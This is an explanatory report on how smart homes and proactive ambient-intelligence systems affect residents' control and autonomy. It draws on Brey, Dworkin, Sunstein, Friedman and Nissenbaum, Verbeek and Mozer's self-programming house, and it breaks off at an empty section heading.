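# User autonomy in environments that decide and act on people's behalf

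## Environments that act for the people in them

Ambient intelligence refers to networked sensors, software and devices that are built into everyday surroundings and that recognise and respond to the people present. A small example is a thermostat that learns when a family comes home. Many of these systems are also proactive, meaning that they infer what somebody wants and act without waiting for a command. Engineers have mostly presented this as a convenience, while philosophers and designers have asked how it affects people's control over their surroundings and their ability to run their own lives.

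### From sensing to correction

*Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (Brey, 2006) opens with a scenario taken from other researchers. A young mother drives home with her baby. A camera at the house recognises her, and the house turns off the alarm, unlocks the front door as she walks up and sets the lights to a brightness it has learned from her. The refrigerator records what the family eats and what they have used up since the last shopping trip. It then makes a shopping list, gets prices from five supermarkets, sends the order to the cheapest and directs her there. Her cart is already full when she arrives. She adds three more things on impulse and checks out.

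Those three things are all she decides about groceries in the story. The rest happens in a series of steps, and she could in principle intervene at each one.

| Step | What happens | Where the resident can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera films the approach to the house; a tracking system registers what leaves the kitchen cabinets | Leave a sensor out, cover it or switch it off |
| Profiling | Software builds up a record of her habits: brightness, food, times of day | Fill in, correct or delete the record |
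| Inference | From the record and the latest readings, the software concludes that she has come home and that the milk is running out | Contradict the conclusion, if the system displays it |
| Choice of action | The software settles on unlocking the door and on buying from the cheapest shop | Set rules and limits beforehand, or require a question before each purchase |
| Action | The bolt moves and the order goes out | Stop it, if there is time |
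| Correction | The light is too bright, or the order is wrong | Dim the lamp, relock the door, cancel or return the goods |

Intervening early is blunt because a person who covers the camera disables everything that depends on recognising her, including the features she likes. Intervening late lets her reverse only the action she objects to, but she has to do it every time, and some actions are harder to undo than others. She can dim a lamp in a second, but if a door opens for the wrong person, locking it again doesn't remove the person who is already in the hall.

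The inference step is difficult because residents cannot see it. They see a lit lamp and have to guess what the system concluded. The choice of action can also hide a value judgement in what looks like a technical setting. Somebody decided that the refrigerator should choose by price alone and ignore quality, distance and loyalty to the corner shop. The mother's shopping follows her own policy or the manufacturer's, depending on which of them set that rule.

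The steps also form a loop. When she dims the lamp, the house can sense that too, and it adds the new brightness to her profile. Her corrections are therefore one way she instructs the system, whether or not she intends to.

### Control and autonomy

Control here means the power to bring about, prevent or change what happens in one's surroundings. Autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own goals and values, decide by them and act on the decision, which is close to Brey's definition. A person can lose one without losing the other. Someone who hires an accountant, for example, gives up control over a tax return but loses no autonomy, provided that they chose to do so for their own reasons and can take the work back. Engineers also call machines autonomous when they run without supervision. Keeping the word for people is less confusing, so this report describes a machine by its level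 of automation, which is how much of the deciding and acting it does before a person becomes involved.

Delegation connects the two. A person delegates when they hand a system a decision, or just the power to carry one out. The mother in the story has handed over control of the bolt on her door, but it is less clear that she meant to hand over the choice of supermarket. Consent is her permission for what the system does. In a house it is nearly always standing consent, which a person gives once, in advance, for a class of actions, because people don't want to approve every change to the lights. Override is when she stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing.

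*Design for Human Autonomy*, a white paper from the Delft University of Technology (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three ideas of autonomy. Autonomy as agency is an empirical matter of whether people can make intentional decisions and control their own actions. Autonomy as freedom is a political demand that people should be able to choose without outside interference. Autonomy as responsibility is a moral demand that they should be able to give reasons for their choices.

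The difference between agency and freedom matters in the design of a house. Suppose that the heating keeps the bedroom at 18 degrees and the resident wants 21. If the control panel does not let her change it, she has lost some freedom but kept her agency, because she has made up her mind and knows what she is being denied. Now suppose that the system has set the temperature for years, smoothly enough that she no longer has a view on it and could not say how to change it. Nobody is interfering with her, but she has stopped making decisions in that part of her life. An override button solves the first problem but does little about the second.

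Van de Poel and colleagues stress that how much any of this matters depends on the person and the setting. A door that unlocks itself may let someone who cannot turn a key go out alone instead of waiting for help. But the researchers also warn against assuming what disabled people want. Some designs pressure disabled people to live as much like everyone else as possible, when they may have worked out their own ways of doing things and their own idea of independence.

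### The case for taking people out of the loop

Ambient intelligence builds on ubiquitous computing, which Mark Weiser, the chief technologist of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, described in 1991. He envisioned computers spreading through everyday surroundings until people used them as unthinkingly as a light switch. The electronics company Philips proposed ambient intelligence in 1999, adding interfaces that adapt to the user. Brey names two features that let the system adapt. Profiling fits its behaviour to a person's habits, and context awareness fits it to the current situation. The European Union made ambient intelligence the leading theme of its information technology research for 2002 to 2006 and funded it with 3.7 billion euros.

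A person still operates Weiser's light switch. David Tennenhouse, who had directed the information technology office of DARPA, the US military's research agency, before he moved to Intel, argued for computing that acts without a person operating it. In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse (2000) wrote that computer science had spent forty years on interactive computing, in which a person gives a command and waits for the answer. But the laptops, desktops and servers that his field had been serving would take only about 150 million of the eight billion or more processors that the world would install that year, or about two per cent. Most of the rest would sit inside other objects, in contact with their physical surroundings and not with a user.

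Tennenhouse argued that people should move "above the loop", where they would set policy and supervise while machines sense and act. He gave two reasons. First, interactive computing holds a machine to its operator's pace, but many useful systems have to react faster than that; his example is antilock brakes. Second, with thousands of processors for each person, nobody can attend to them individually. In Brey's paraphrase, people who stand between a computer and its surroundings are no more than glorified input and output devices, doing by hand what the computer could do without them. Relieved of this work, they can turn to things that matter more.

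The premise about speed is convincing for brakes but has little bearing on a house. Groceries and bedroom lighting do not require a response in milliseconds, and asking the resident would take a few seconds of her time. The premise about number does apply at home and is a good reason to delegate many small things, but it does not establish which things are small. Tennenhouse listed the questions of delegation, safety and accountability that arise when computers get authority to decide for people, but put them beyond the scope of his article.

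Want, Pering and Tennenhouse (2003) discussed the matter in slightly more detail in a later Intel paper, *Comparing autonomic and proactive computing*. They wanted systems that "anticipate our needs and act on our behalf", but under human supervision and without full automation. Their model was ordinary central heating, which runs unnoticed on a timetable until someone feels cold and overrides it. With more sensors and access to the family calendar, it could also allow for late working days and holidays. They conceded that heating is an easy example, since most decisions are not as simple as "too hot" or "too cold".

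A harder problem in their account is that the user is meant to stay out of the loop until a critical decision needs guidance. From there the user cannot see such a decision coming, so the system has to recognise it and alert them. This kind of supervision can therefore be no more reliable than the system's ability to detect when it is needed.

Streitz, Charitos and colleagues (2019), in *Grand challenges for ambient intelligence and implications for design contexts*, start from the same facts but reach a nearly opposite conclusion. They want people to "own the loop". They accept that nobody can process all the data or make all the decisions, so they want each person to be able to set how much the system does alone. This seems the more attractive position, but, as they acknowledge, users can only choose among settings that designers built in beforehand.

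The term proactive has since acquired a narrower meaning. Lee (2026), in a survey also called *Proactive Computing*, distinguishes proactive systems from reactive, context-aware and predictive ones. For example, a reactive heater responds when someone turns the dial, and a context-aware heater shuts down when the house is empty. A predictive system estimates that the resident will be back at six. A proactive system also decides whether to act on that estimate and, if so, starts the boiler at half past five. Lee considers the main research problem to be getting from a prediction to a justified intervention, which better predictions alone will not solve.

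### The off-switch in the 2001 report

The European programme had its own founding document, *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001). An advisory group to the European Commission ordered these scenarios about life in 2010, and 35 experts wrote them. Although the group admired technology that nobody notices, the report's conditions for public acceptance included that ordinary people should be able to control the technology: "the 'off-switch' should be within reach". Ducatel and colleagues gave the reason that such systems could easily take on an aspect of "them controlling us". They also recorded a consistent demand from the experts for "some kind of volume control or on/off switch", so that people could decide what level of access they had, on which issue and when.

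A volume control is a more useful idea than a switch because it allows for degrees. In one scenario, Maria, a travelling saleswoman, has something like it on her wrist-worn communicator. She raises the threshold before a difficult meeting so that only emergency messages get through, and lowers it afterwards.

The report's social conditions include the switch, but its five technology requirements include no means of stopping the system. They are unobtrusive hardware, seamless communications, large device networks, natural interfaces, and dependability with security. A switch within reach is also in some tension with the report's hope that using these computers would become "as imperceptible as using our own body and brain", because people have trouble switching off what they do not notice.

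The story of Dimitrios, an office worker, shows the problem with delegation better than any of the report's recommendations. He wears a device that learns from his behaviour and answers calls in a good imitation of his voice. He programmed part of it himself and intended to keep it up to date, but never did. While he drinks his coffee, the device takes a call from his wife and tries to put her off. It also helps a stranger who has left his heart medicine at home, using the fact that Dimitrios takes the same drugs, though it withholds his name. Then it rates his wife's call as urgent after all and rings him. The report presents this as a pleasant picture of the near future. Dimitrios did delegate, but through instructions he had not kept up to date, and a switch to stop the device would have helped him only if he had known at the time that there was something to stop.

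### Brey's paradox

Advocates of ambient intelligence promised people more control over their surroundings. Brey found it odd that people would get this control by handing control to machines, so that "control is to be gained by giving it away". He thinks this could work if people gain more than they lose, and he describes both the gains and the losses.

Environments that act for people can benefit them by responding more readily to their deliberate actions, as when a stereo starts at a snap of the fingers. They can also supply detailed, personal information that helps people act more successfully. And they can do what people want without any deliberate act, which frees people from routine chores.

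Against these he sets four ways of losing control:

- A smart object does something its user neither needs nor intends, because it has drawn a wrong inference about the person or the situation.
- The object gets the result right in the end, but it tells people how to act, reads meanings into their behaviour that they did not intend, or makes them negotiate to get their own way.
- The object's profile of its user also contains the interests of third parties, such as a firm with something to sell.
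- Third parties use the object to collect information about a person, which gives them power over that person.

The paradox applies to only one of the three gains. Someone who snaps their fingers for music or reads a useful display still makes the decisions and gives up no control. People have to surrender control first, in the hope of getting more back, only when their surroundings act without a deliberate signal. Much of the early advocacy for smart homes doesn't separate these gains, so the plain benefit of an easier switch makes the more doubtful benefit of having no switch seem more appealing.

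The losses also have different remedies. Better software might reduce wrong inferences, and rules on data might restrain third parties. But the loss through negotiation can occur even when a system is accurate and serves only its user. Brey attributes this loss partly to the extra effort and partly to the discomfort of going against an object that supposedly understands you. He quotes a writer who was relieved that the things in his home were dumb, because they left him feeling in control. Brey expects some people to spend time learning how their devices work in order to work around them, which would offset some of the labour the devices are meant to save.

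Brey also sorts these effects under Isaiah Berlin's two kinds of freedom, but he seems to swap the labels. He defines negative freedom as the absence of interference and positive freedom as being one's own master, then ties positive freedom to control over the environment and negative freedom to control over one's own thoughts, but this does not affect the gains and losses themselves.

In his account, ambient intelligence could add control without taking any away only if it were nearly always right about people's wishes, let them correct its actions easily and kept third parties out. He thought it unlikely to meet all three conditions.

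### What home assistants do unasked in 2026

The closest product on sale to the house in Brey's story is a voice assistant built on a large language model, the kind of software behind modern chatbots. The two best-known are Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home. Gemini for Home opened to early users in October 2025 and, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*, has since replaced the older Google Assistant on the company's home speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells. Amazon advertises Alexa+ as its "most proactive AI assistant yet" and counts more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide, though not all run the new version.

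These products do some things without being asked at the time. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, describes a system that combines signals from many sensors so that Alexa+ can learn the patterns of a home. Its examples are a morning routine that starts when the assistant recognises a particular person, and an alert about an unlocked garage door. Google's cameras generate descriptions of what they record. Google says a new camera can report "Sergei walking with a dog" where an older one would have reported a person. A daily summary collects the events.

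Much of the rest is closer to a standing order. A resident types what they want to happen, and Gemini turns the sentence into an automation, a rule that then runs by itself. Google also suggests automations based on the devices a household owns, and since July 2026 it has offered more ready-made ones so that people need not start from "a blank canvas" (Google, quoted in Droid Life, 2026). Google's release notes (2026) list events that can trigger a rule, such as a security system being armed.

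With rules of this kind, residents choose the action themselves or at least approve it. The newer camera automations that Engadget describes give them somewhat less control. Residents still accept the rule, but the trigger is now something Gemini recognises in the camera's pictures. If a resident sets a lamp to come on when a visitor arrives, rather than at seven, Gemini decides who counts as a visitor and the resident no longer knows in advance when the lamp will come on.

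Purchasing is less automated. Alexa+ can book a table or order a delivery, but in Amazon's descriptions the customer starts the process by speaking. The assistant can then make suggestions. *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), which Amazon wrote for prospective partners, describes a customer asking about a faulty washing machine and Alexa+ suggesting a search for a repairer through Thumbtack, a partner company. These companies do not yet describe a refrigerator that chooses a supermarket and places the order itself.

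A household gives permission for Gemini for Home once. Under the terms in Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, opting in covers every eligible device in the home, including devices added later. Everyone who lives there can then use the features.

The products are also less dependable than advertised. In November 2026 Google issued another round of fixes, along with digital house keys and wider controls over automations. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, noted that Google's customers had repeatedly had trouble turning off the bedroom lights or setting a timer as Gemini took over. Failures like these are irritating but easy to spot, because the customer has just said what they wanted. When a routine starts unasked, the resident has no request to check the result against and must notice the mistake without that help.

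## Whether delegating decisions adds to self-determination or reduces it

Some changes are harder to notice than a routine that misfires, because nothing goes wrong. Nora, for example, might let her house control her bedroom lighting at night. She used to read under a bright lamp and switch it off when she felt tired. Now the house dims the room from half past ten, shifts the light towards amber and turns it off at about eleven. She corrects it often in the first weeks and hardly ever after a few months. A year later, she stays in a hotel with ordinary lamps and finds she doesn't know how bright she wants the room or when she wants it dark.

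Someone who delegates decisions by choice may well sleep better than before, but philosophers would disagree about whether she has lost some autonomy. Those who think autonomy consists in approving of how one's life runs will tend to say she hasn't, while those who think it consists in being able to make up one's own mind have more reason to worry.

### Approving of the arrangement

Much of the case for delegation rests on the work of the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. He started from the observation that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) argued that a person is autonomous only if they identify with what moves them to act, roughly meaning that they accept it as their own on reflection. They must also have come to identify with it without improper influences such as brainwashing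 or manipulation, a condition he called procedural independence.

Nora meets both conditions when she hands over the lighting. She would rather read than adjust lamps, she is content to be that sort of person, and nobody tricked her into it. On this account, she exercises autonomy by delegating, even though she no longer decides how bright the room is. She does not have to renew her approval every night. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999), a thesis on Dworkin's theory, points out that people can act on a judgement they reached earlier, provided they could give reasons for it if asked.

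After a year, though, Nora can give reasons for the arrangement but none for the settings. Whether this is enough for autonomy depends on which version of Dworkin's theory one takes. He later dropped the requirement that people identify with their motives and asked only that they be able to question whether they do. Nora has that capacity, since the hotel lamp prompted her to ask, but she has no answer. Vice objects that on the later version someone could have every skill of reflection, never use any of them and still count as autonomous. This seems a serious objection to a theory meant to describe how a person lives.

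Dworkin might reply that bedroom lighting hardly bears on autonomy. *Ecological preferences and patient autonomy*, an article on medical decisions, notes that he took autonomy to describe a whole way of living. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that the word can also apply to one area of life. Addicted smokers, for example, can be autonomous in general and still lack control over their smoking. So it makes sense to ask about Nora's autonomy at bedtime, even if the answer matters little to the rest of her life.

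Another objection is that a person's approval may not be their own. *Smoking & autonomy*, an article on tobacco policy, describes the problem as an infinite regress: if a desire is a person's own because a higher desire endorses it, something must make the higher desire theirs too, and so on. The same problem arises when Nora says after a year that she is happy with the house, because living with it may have produced that answer. Procedural independence is supposed to exclude approval with the wrong origin, but every habit has some history, so it is hard to say which origins are wrong.

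### Choosing not to choose

Dworkin also denied that having more choices is always better. *Dworkin on Choice*, course notes from Pomona College, explains why an extra option seems unable to make people worse off: they don't have to take it. One of Dworkin's cases is prenatal testing. Once parents can find out that a fetus has Down's syndrome and can legally end the pregnancy, having the child becomes more a matter of choice. They can decline the test, but they can't go back to having nothing to decline, and other people may now hold them responsible for the outcome.

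Responsibility for a lamp isn't much of a burden, so this argument barely applies to Nora. It also supports having fewer options, such as a lamp with one brightness, rather than delegating decisions. The house keeps the whole range of settings and picks one for her every night. A later philosophy paper, *Do we have too much choice*, argues that further increases in people's choices are both possible and desirable. One can agree and still think that Nora needn't make all her choices herself.

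In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) argued that institutions can behave paternalistically when they insist that people choose. If a company makes a customer take a decision she would rather leave to someone else, it overrules her judgement about how to use her time and attention. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". In his view, whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm a mistake would do.

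Using the switch herself would take Nora ten seconds a night, or about an hour a year, and the wrong brightness does her no lasting harm, so her dislike of bothering with it can reasonably settle the matter. But an error can only be measured against a wish. As Nora's own views on lighting fade, fewer of the house's choices count as errors. The arrangement then does better on Sunstein's test because her views have faded, which ought to count against it. Sunstein does allow that people learn by choosing and that this can be a reason to have them do it. But the loss of that learning is easy to leave out, because it builds up slowly and the person affected has no cause to complain.

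### Tying oneself to the mast

Delegation can also help people do what they have already decided to do. Suppose Nora often reads until two in the morning and regrets it at work. She sets the lights to go off at eleven and tells the house to ignore any request from her to turn them back on before six. Philosophers call this self-binding, or a Ulysses arrangement. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin used the story to argue that a person can give up freedom for a while and gain more say over the course of their life. The crew respect Ulysses's autonomy by leaving him tied up, because he decided beforehand which of his wishes should count.

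This works for Ulysses because he knows the danger, sets the rule himself and needs it only until the ship has passed the island. Nora's lights-out rule is fairly similar, but her original bedtime routine is not, because she had no weakness she wanted help with and set no end date. A manufacturer that made the lights hard to turn back on could not use Ulysses as a defense, because he asked to be tied up.

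Nora was calm and well rested when she set the lights-out rule, which is a reason to trust her judgement then. But at half past eleven she may know something she didn't know earlier, such as that she has tomorrow off. A crew could take this into account, but simple software can't, so a ten-minute delay before the lights come back might serve her better than a refusal. The delay would stop her from acting on most impulses and still let her act on a good reason.

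### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Brey doubts that even a perfectly obedient house would leave its owner in charge. Suppose the house correctly guesses what its owner wants and serves nobody else. If she relies on its judgement about her wishes, she has still handed that judgement to another agent. Brey argues that an agent that can tell people what they want and what they should decide "is still, in a way, our master", even if it is also their slave.

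People give up more control to the house Brey describes than they do when they defer to another person, as Nora might when she follows her doctor's advice about sleep. The doctor advises her on how to get something she wants, while the house also determines what she wants. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a doctor may persuade her that she should care more about sleep. Still, she can disagree with the doctor, whereas the house turns down the light without needing her agreement.

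Brey does think that a system that correctly infers someone's needs and informs them may improve their self-understanding and so make them more autonomous. For instance, Nora might learn from her house that she sleeps badly after reading late. She only benefits in this way if she sees the information and uses it herself. If the house acts on it without telling her, she may sleep better but won't learn this about herself. If it tells her something she doesn't recognise in herself, she has to decide whether to trust the machine or her own judgement. Brey thinks people lose control whichever they distrust, though someone who checks the claim against a few nights' sleep seems to lose very little.

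A separate worry is that people who stop deciding get worse at it. The classic source is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In a passage that Vice quotes, Mill wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation", whereas someone who chooses it himself uses all his faculties. Mill granted that a person who lets the world choose might still end up on a good path, but he thought it also mattered what kind of person he was.

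Mill was writing about plans of life, and nobody's character depends on controlling the lighting. Nora could probably find out what lighting she likes within a week. Other abilities, such as managing money or planning a family's meals, take longer to recover. Small delegations can also add up. Vice treats autonomy as a matter of degree and argues that control over the character of one's life depends partly on control over individual choices. Handing over the lighting matters little for Nora's autonomy, but it would matter more if she had also handed over her food, her music, her calendar and her replies to friends, even with a sensible reason for each.

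Vice's most telling example is Stevens, the English butler who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. He has devoted his life to serving Lord Darlington and trusts his employer's judgement on matters he thinks a butler should not judge. He has thought about what makes a great butler and wants to be one. Vice argues that he satisfies both of Dworkin's conditions but is clearly not autonomous. She would instead require a more radical kind of reflection, which examines the values a person normally takes for granted, and competence, the ability to act on the results. What someone endorses matters too, because some values discourage the reflection that would test them. A value such as "the house knows best" could have that effect, though Nora would have to apply it to much more than the bedroom before she resembled Stevens.

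### Wishes that adjust to the system

Nora's wishes may also have adjusted to what the house offers. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Van de Poel and colleagues describe a simulation of a book recommender in which hidden influence could lead users' preferences away from their original intentions. A simulation can show how such a drift might happen but not how often it does. The drift is also plausible with lighting, because people get used to an amber room the way they get used to less salt.

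The drift would be hard to detect from the house's own records. Say that Nora corrected the lights on twenty evenings in the first month and on none in the twelfth. The records would be the same whether the software had learned her tastes, as the manufacturer would naturally conclude, or had learned nothing and Nora had stopped caring, or each side accounted for half of the change. To tell these apart, someone would have to let her choose the lighting for a while without starting from the house's settings.

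Whether this kind of drift harms her autonomy is disputed. Van de Poel and colleagues cite researchers who hold that manipulation leads people to act for reasons that are not authentically theirs, and others who hold that a person can be "manipulated while being fully personally autonomous". Much may depend on whether the designer cares what she ends up wanting. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) introduces a University of Bristol analysis of software agents that stand between people and the things they read, watch or buy, and that are "not designed to be neutral" about what users choose. The designer of a shopping assistant may well want users to prefer a particular brand, while the designer of a lighting system has no obvious reason to want them to prefer amber light.

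### Which properties of an agent matter

The arguments so far are mostly about the person. In *User Autonomy*, written for a 1996 workshop, the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum looked instead at the software. They describe a colleague, Jim, who was delighted with his new video-conferencing equipment until the first call ended and he found that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He attached an index card to the camera as a flap and sewed a small felt bag for the microphone.

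A year later, in *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) discussed programs that carry out tasks for a user. Researchers at the time judged these agents by criteria such as competence, efficiency, reliability and trust. The two proposed adding user autonomy, since an agent could score well on all of these and still leave its user with little say. They defined autonomy much as Brey later did. In *User Autonomy*, the report on the 1996 workshop, Friedman (1998) adapted their framework into four properties of a system, which also apply to Nora's house.

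| Property | How it can undermine autonomy | What to ask about Nora's lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system can't do what the user wants, as with a microphone that has no switch | Can she have a bright lamp at midnight at all? |
| Complexity | The system can do it, but only through steps that are too long or difficult for the user | Does it take one touch, or five menus on a phone? |
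| Knowledge | The user sees results but not the rules behind them, as with a mail filter that deletes messages | Can she find out why the room goes dark at eleven? |
| Misrepresentation | The user has false information about what the system does | Does "learns your preferences" on the box describe what the software really does? |

The row on knowledge is the most demanding. Friedman notes that some agents explained a recommendation by citing a similar case where they had recommended the same thing. This hides the rule, so users can't tell whether the agent follows their principles or merely happens to agree with them. Knowledge also affects what people can undo. In one of the workshop's cases, the Macintosh installer automatically added new files and sometimes moved or deleted old ones. Users often couldn't fully reverse an installation because they didn't know which files it had affected.

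Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1997 paper also considers justifiable limits on user autonomy, and the report on the workshop gives safety as an example. Another case in the report is a program for teaching US Navy technicians to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and students who explored them understood the plant well. But the Navy wanted everyone to learn one procedure, partly because crews rotate and a fixed routine is easier to carry out under stress. The workshop participants saw good reasons on both sides and concluded that "autonomy is situated".

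The four properties can help show what is wrong with a bad system, but a good system could pass on all of them without changing Nora's situation. Her lamp can be bright, the control is on the wall, the app explains the rule and the box is truthful. Her problem is that she has no goal for the system to frustrate. Friedman allows that people may discover goals by using a technology, so perhaps Nora has discovered that she likes amber light. The workshop recommends letting users explore, with results that are quick, gradual and reversible, which suggests a way to tell discovery from habit. Nora has discovered something about herself if she has tried the alternatives and come back to amber, but this is hard to say if she has only stopped objecting.

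### Verbeek's reply

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek would question how these objections frame the problem. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), he argues that technologies always help shape what people perceive and do, so looking for a decision free of their influence makes no sense. His best-known example is obstetric ultrasound, which presents the fetus as a possible patient, separate from its mother, and turns expectant parents into people who must decide about its life. Dworkin used prenatal testing to show that an added choice can be unwelcome. For Verbeek, the scan also helps shape the people who choose, and even declining it is a decision that exists only because of the technology.

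He draws on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher of power, for a different idea of freedom. If influence is everywhere, freedom has to lie in how people relate to it rather than in escaping it: whether they notice it, take a position on it and help shape its effect on their lives.

This argument answers one version of the complaint about Nora's house, that it has replaced her true preference with an artificial one. A critic who says this has to explain where the true preference came from. Nora formed it while using an electric lamp, and electric light had already changed when people go to sleep. She had no wishes about lighting untouched by technology for the house to corrupt. Brey's fear of a master is also less alarming if something in the bedroom has always shaped people's preferences in a similar way.

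But the critics can grant that all technology shapes action and keep most of their case, because Verbeek's reply doesn't settle who should decide. A lamp influences Nora but leaves her to decide when to switch it off, while the house also makes that decision for her. Verbeek recognises that ambient intelligence differs from a tool people pick up and use, since people live inside it and it responds to them.

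Verbeek's account of freedom is more useful as a test, and here it supports the critics. To relate freely to an influence, Nora has to be aware of it. A house that works so smoothly that she forgets about it prevents that awareness more effectively than a clumsy one would. By Verbeek's standard, she became less free at bedtime over the year and a little freer in the hotel, when she noticed what had happened.

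### Four conditions for delegation

These arguments suggest that delegation respects autonomy when the person endorses it, understands it, limits it and can revoke it, though all four conditions are controversial.

Nora endorses the arrangement only if she wants the house to decide, for reasons she accepts as her own. Dworkin's early theory requires this endorsement, while his later one requires only that she be able to ask herself whether she endorses the arrangement. Sunstein would often accept a default she never actively chose, as long as she could easily opt out. Vice would object that endorsement is not enough, since Stevens endorses his own subservience. Verbeek could accept the endorsement condition if it did not require her reasons to be free of technology's influence.

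Friedman and Nissenbaum care most about understanding. On their view, Nora should know what the house decides, from what evidence and by whose rules. Sunstein could reply that learning all this takes up the time and attention she meant to save by delegating. One sentence would be enough to explain a light that dims at half past ten. Brey doubts that one sentence would be enough for more capable systems, because their reasoning may become harder to explain as they get better at guessing what people want. If so, the understanding condition would rule out the systems that engineers most want to build, at least for decisions where a mistake matters.

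Limits on delegation are hard to draw. Nora handed over control of a room's brightness, but a house that turns the light off at eleven largely decides when she goes to bed, which she might have refused to delegate. A sensible limit would therefore cover the effects of the system's choices as well as the devices it controls. Dworkin's theory cannot require such a limit, because it does not restrict what an autonomous person may endorse, and someone could on reflection hand over nearly everything. Mill and Vice would both say that a person who did this had given up what made the choice worth respecting.

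The right to revoke a delegation conflicts with self-binding, since ropes that Ulysses could untie would be useless to him. A defender of Ulysses arrangements might reject that right entirely or, more moderately, let Nora cancel her lights-out rule in the morning but not at midnight. Friedman and Nissenbaum would also accept exceptions for safety. How people can withdraw a permission in practice is a question about consent, but Nora also needs some idea of what she would do instead. As a modest remedy, the house could occasionally give her control of the lights for a week, with no suggested setting. If she ends up with dim amber light at half past ten, she has good reason to let the house keep managing them. If she reads under a bright lamp until midnight and enjoys it, the automatic settings have been wrong for her for some time, and she had no way to find out while the house controlled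 the lights.

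## How a system works out what its user wants

The software in Nora's house had little to learn from except her corrections. Once she stopped making them, it could not tell whether she was content or had stopped caring. Any system that adapts to people faces some version of this problem, because it cannot observe what they want directly and has to infer it from a record of what they do.

### The Neural Network House

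In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Mozer fitted his home, a former schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado, with a system meant to program itself by observing the people who lived there. Mozer argued in *The Neural Network House* (1998) that home automation had never caught on partly because somebody has to program it, which he thought people wouldn't do if they wouldn't even program a video recorder. Sensors in his house recorded light, temperature, sound and movement in each room. Software called ACHE (adaptive control of home environments) could run the heating, hot water, fans and 22 banks of lights.

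ACHE first estimated which rooms had people in them. Motion detectors miss someone who is sitting still, so ACHE treated a room as occupied until it detected movement in a neighbouring room that had been empty. Neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from past examples, then forecast events such as whether someone was about to enter the kitchen. Using these forecasts, a "setpoint generator" chose a target, such as an evening temperature, and a "device regulator" chose the equipment to reach it. Only the setpoint generator contained any information about people's preferences.

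Running the heating all day would keep everyone comfortable, and switching everything off would save the most energy. To balance the two, Mozer expressed both in dollars and had ACHE minimise their average sum:

J = E [ lim (κ→∞) (1/κ) Σ ( d(xₜ) + e(uₜ) ) ]

In this formula, xₜ is the state of the house during time interval t and uₜ is what ACHE does in that interval. The discomfort cost is d, the energy cost is e, and the sum runs over the next κ intervals. E stands for expected value, because the future states are uncertain. Energy prices supply e, but d has no direct source, so Mozer inferred it from behaviour. ACHE counted a manual change to a setting as discomfort and adjusted its later choices, and it counted an untouched setting as a success.

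Discomfort still needed a price. For the heating, Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat* (1997), estimated how much working time a person would lose over a day in a house five degrees too cold, and multiplied it by the person's hourly wage. They ignored the first degree of error and let the cost grow with the square of the rest:

discomfort per hour = (wage × hours lost per day ÷ 24) × (degrees from target − 1)² ÷ 25

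Their simulated resident earned $28 an hour and wanted the house at 22.5°C, and the temperature outside was 0°C. Suppose he would lose one hour of work a day to the cold. A house at 18°C is 4.5 degrees too cold, so the discomfort comes to (28 ÷ 24) × 3.5² ÷ 25, or about 57 cents an hour. The gas costs below follow from their figures for the building and its furnace.

| Temperature held | Gas per hour | Discomfort per hour | Total |
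|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5°C, resident at home | 33 cents | 0 | 33 cents |
| 18°C, resident at home | 27 cents | 57 cents | 84 cents |
| 22.5°C, house empty | 33 cents | 0 | 33 cents |
| 18°C, house empty | 27 cents | 0 | 27 cents |

A warm house is much better if he is at home, and a cool one is slightly better if he isn't. If there is a 50% chance that he is at home, the cool house costs 27 cents plus half of 57 cents, or about 55 cents, so heating is justified even at those odds.

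The formula also gives less weight to the discomfort of people who earn less, a judgement that a resident would never see. Halving the wage halves the price put on the same chill, to 29 cents. Mozer also tried adjusting the price over several months according to what the household was willing to pay for energy. That at least draws on the household's own choices, although willingness to pay also depends on income.

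Mozer and colleagues tested the heating controller in a simulation, using eight months of records of when one resident was actually home. Gas and discomfort together cost $6.77 a day, compared with $7.85 for a constant temperature and $8.12 for a thermostat that turned the heat down during usual working hours. Even irregular lives have patterns, although people often told the researchers that theirs were too irregular to predict. Someone who is out at three in the morning, for example, will probably still be out at four. The simulation is good evidence that software can predict when a person will be home, but no evidence that it can predict what he wants, because the simulated resident always wanted 22.5°C and felt the cold exactly as the formula assumed.

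Mozer tested ACHE's lighting controller, which had to learn preferences, in a real house. The first time someone entered a room, ACHE left the light off. If the person switched it on, ACHE chose the lowest brightness on the next visit and went higher if the person turned it up again. It settled on a brightness after three or four visits. Afterwards ACHE occasionally "tested" the inhabitant with a dimmer light. If nobody complained, the dimmer light eventually became the new setting.

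This procedure finds the dimmest light that people will put up with, which may not be the light they would choose. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) describes a woman with an ordinary thermostat who usually turned the heating up from 64 to 70°F when she got home in winter. She once forgot, and realised only after her husband had come home two days in a row and said the house was cold. ACHE would have recorded her as satisfied at 64. Perhaps she was, and 70 had only been a habit, but the software would not have received her husband's comment.

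### One act, many wishes

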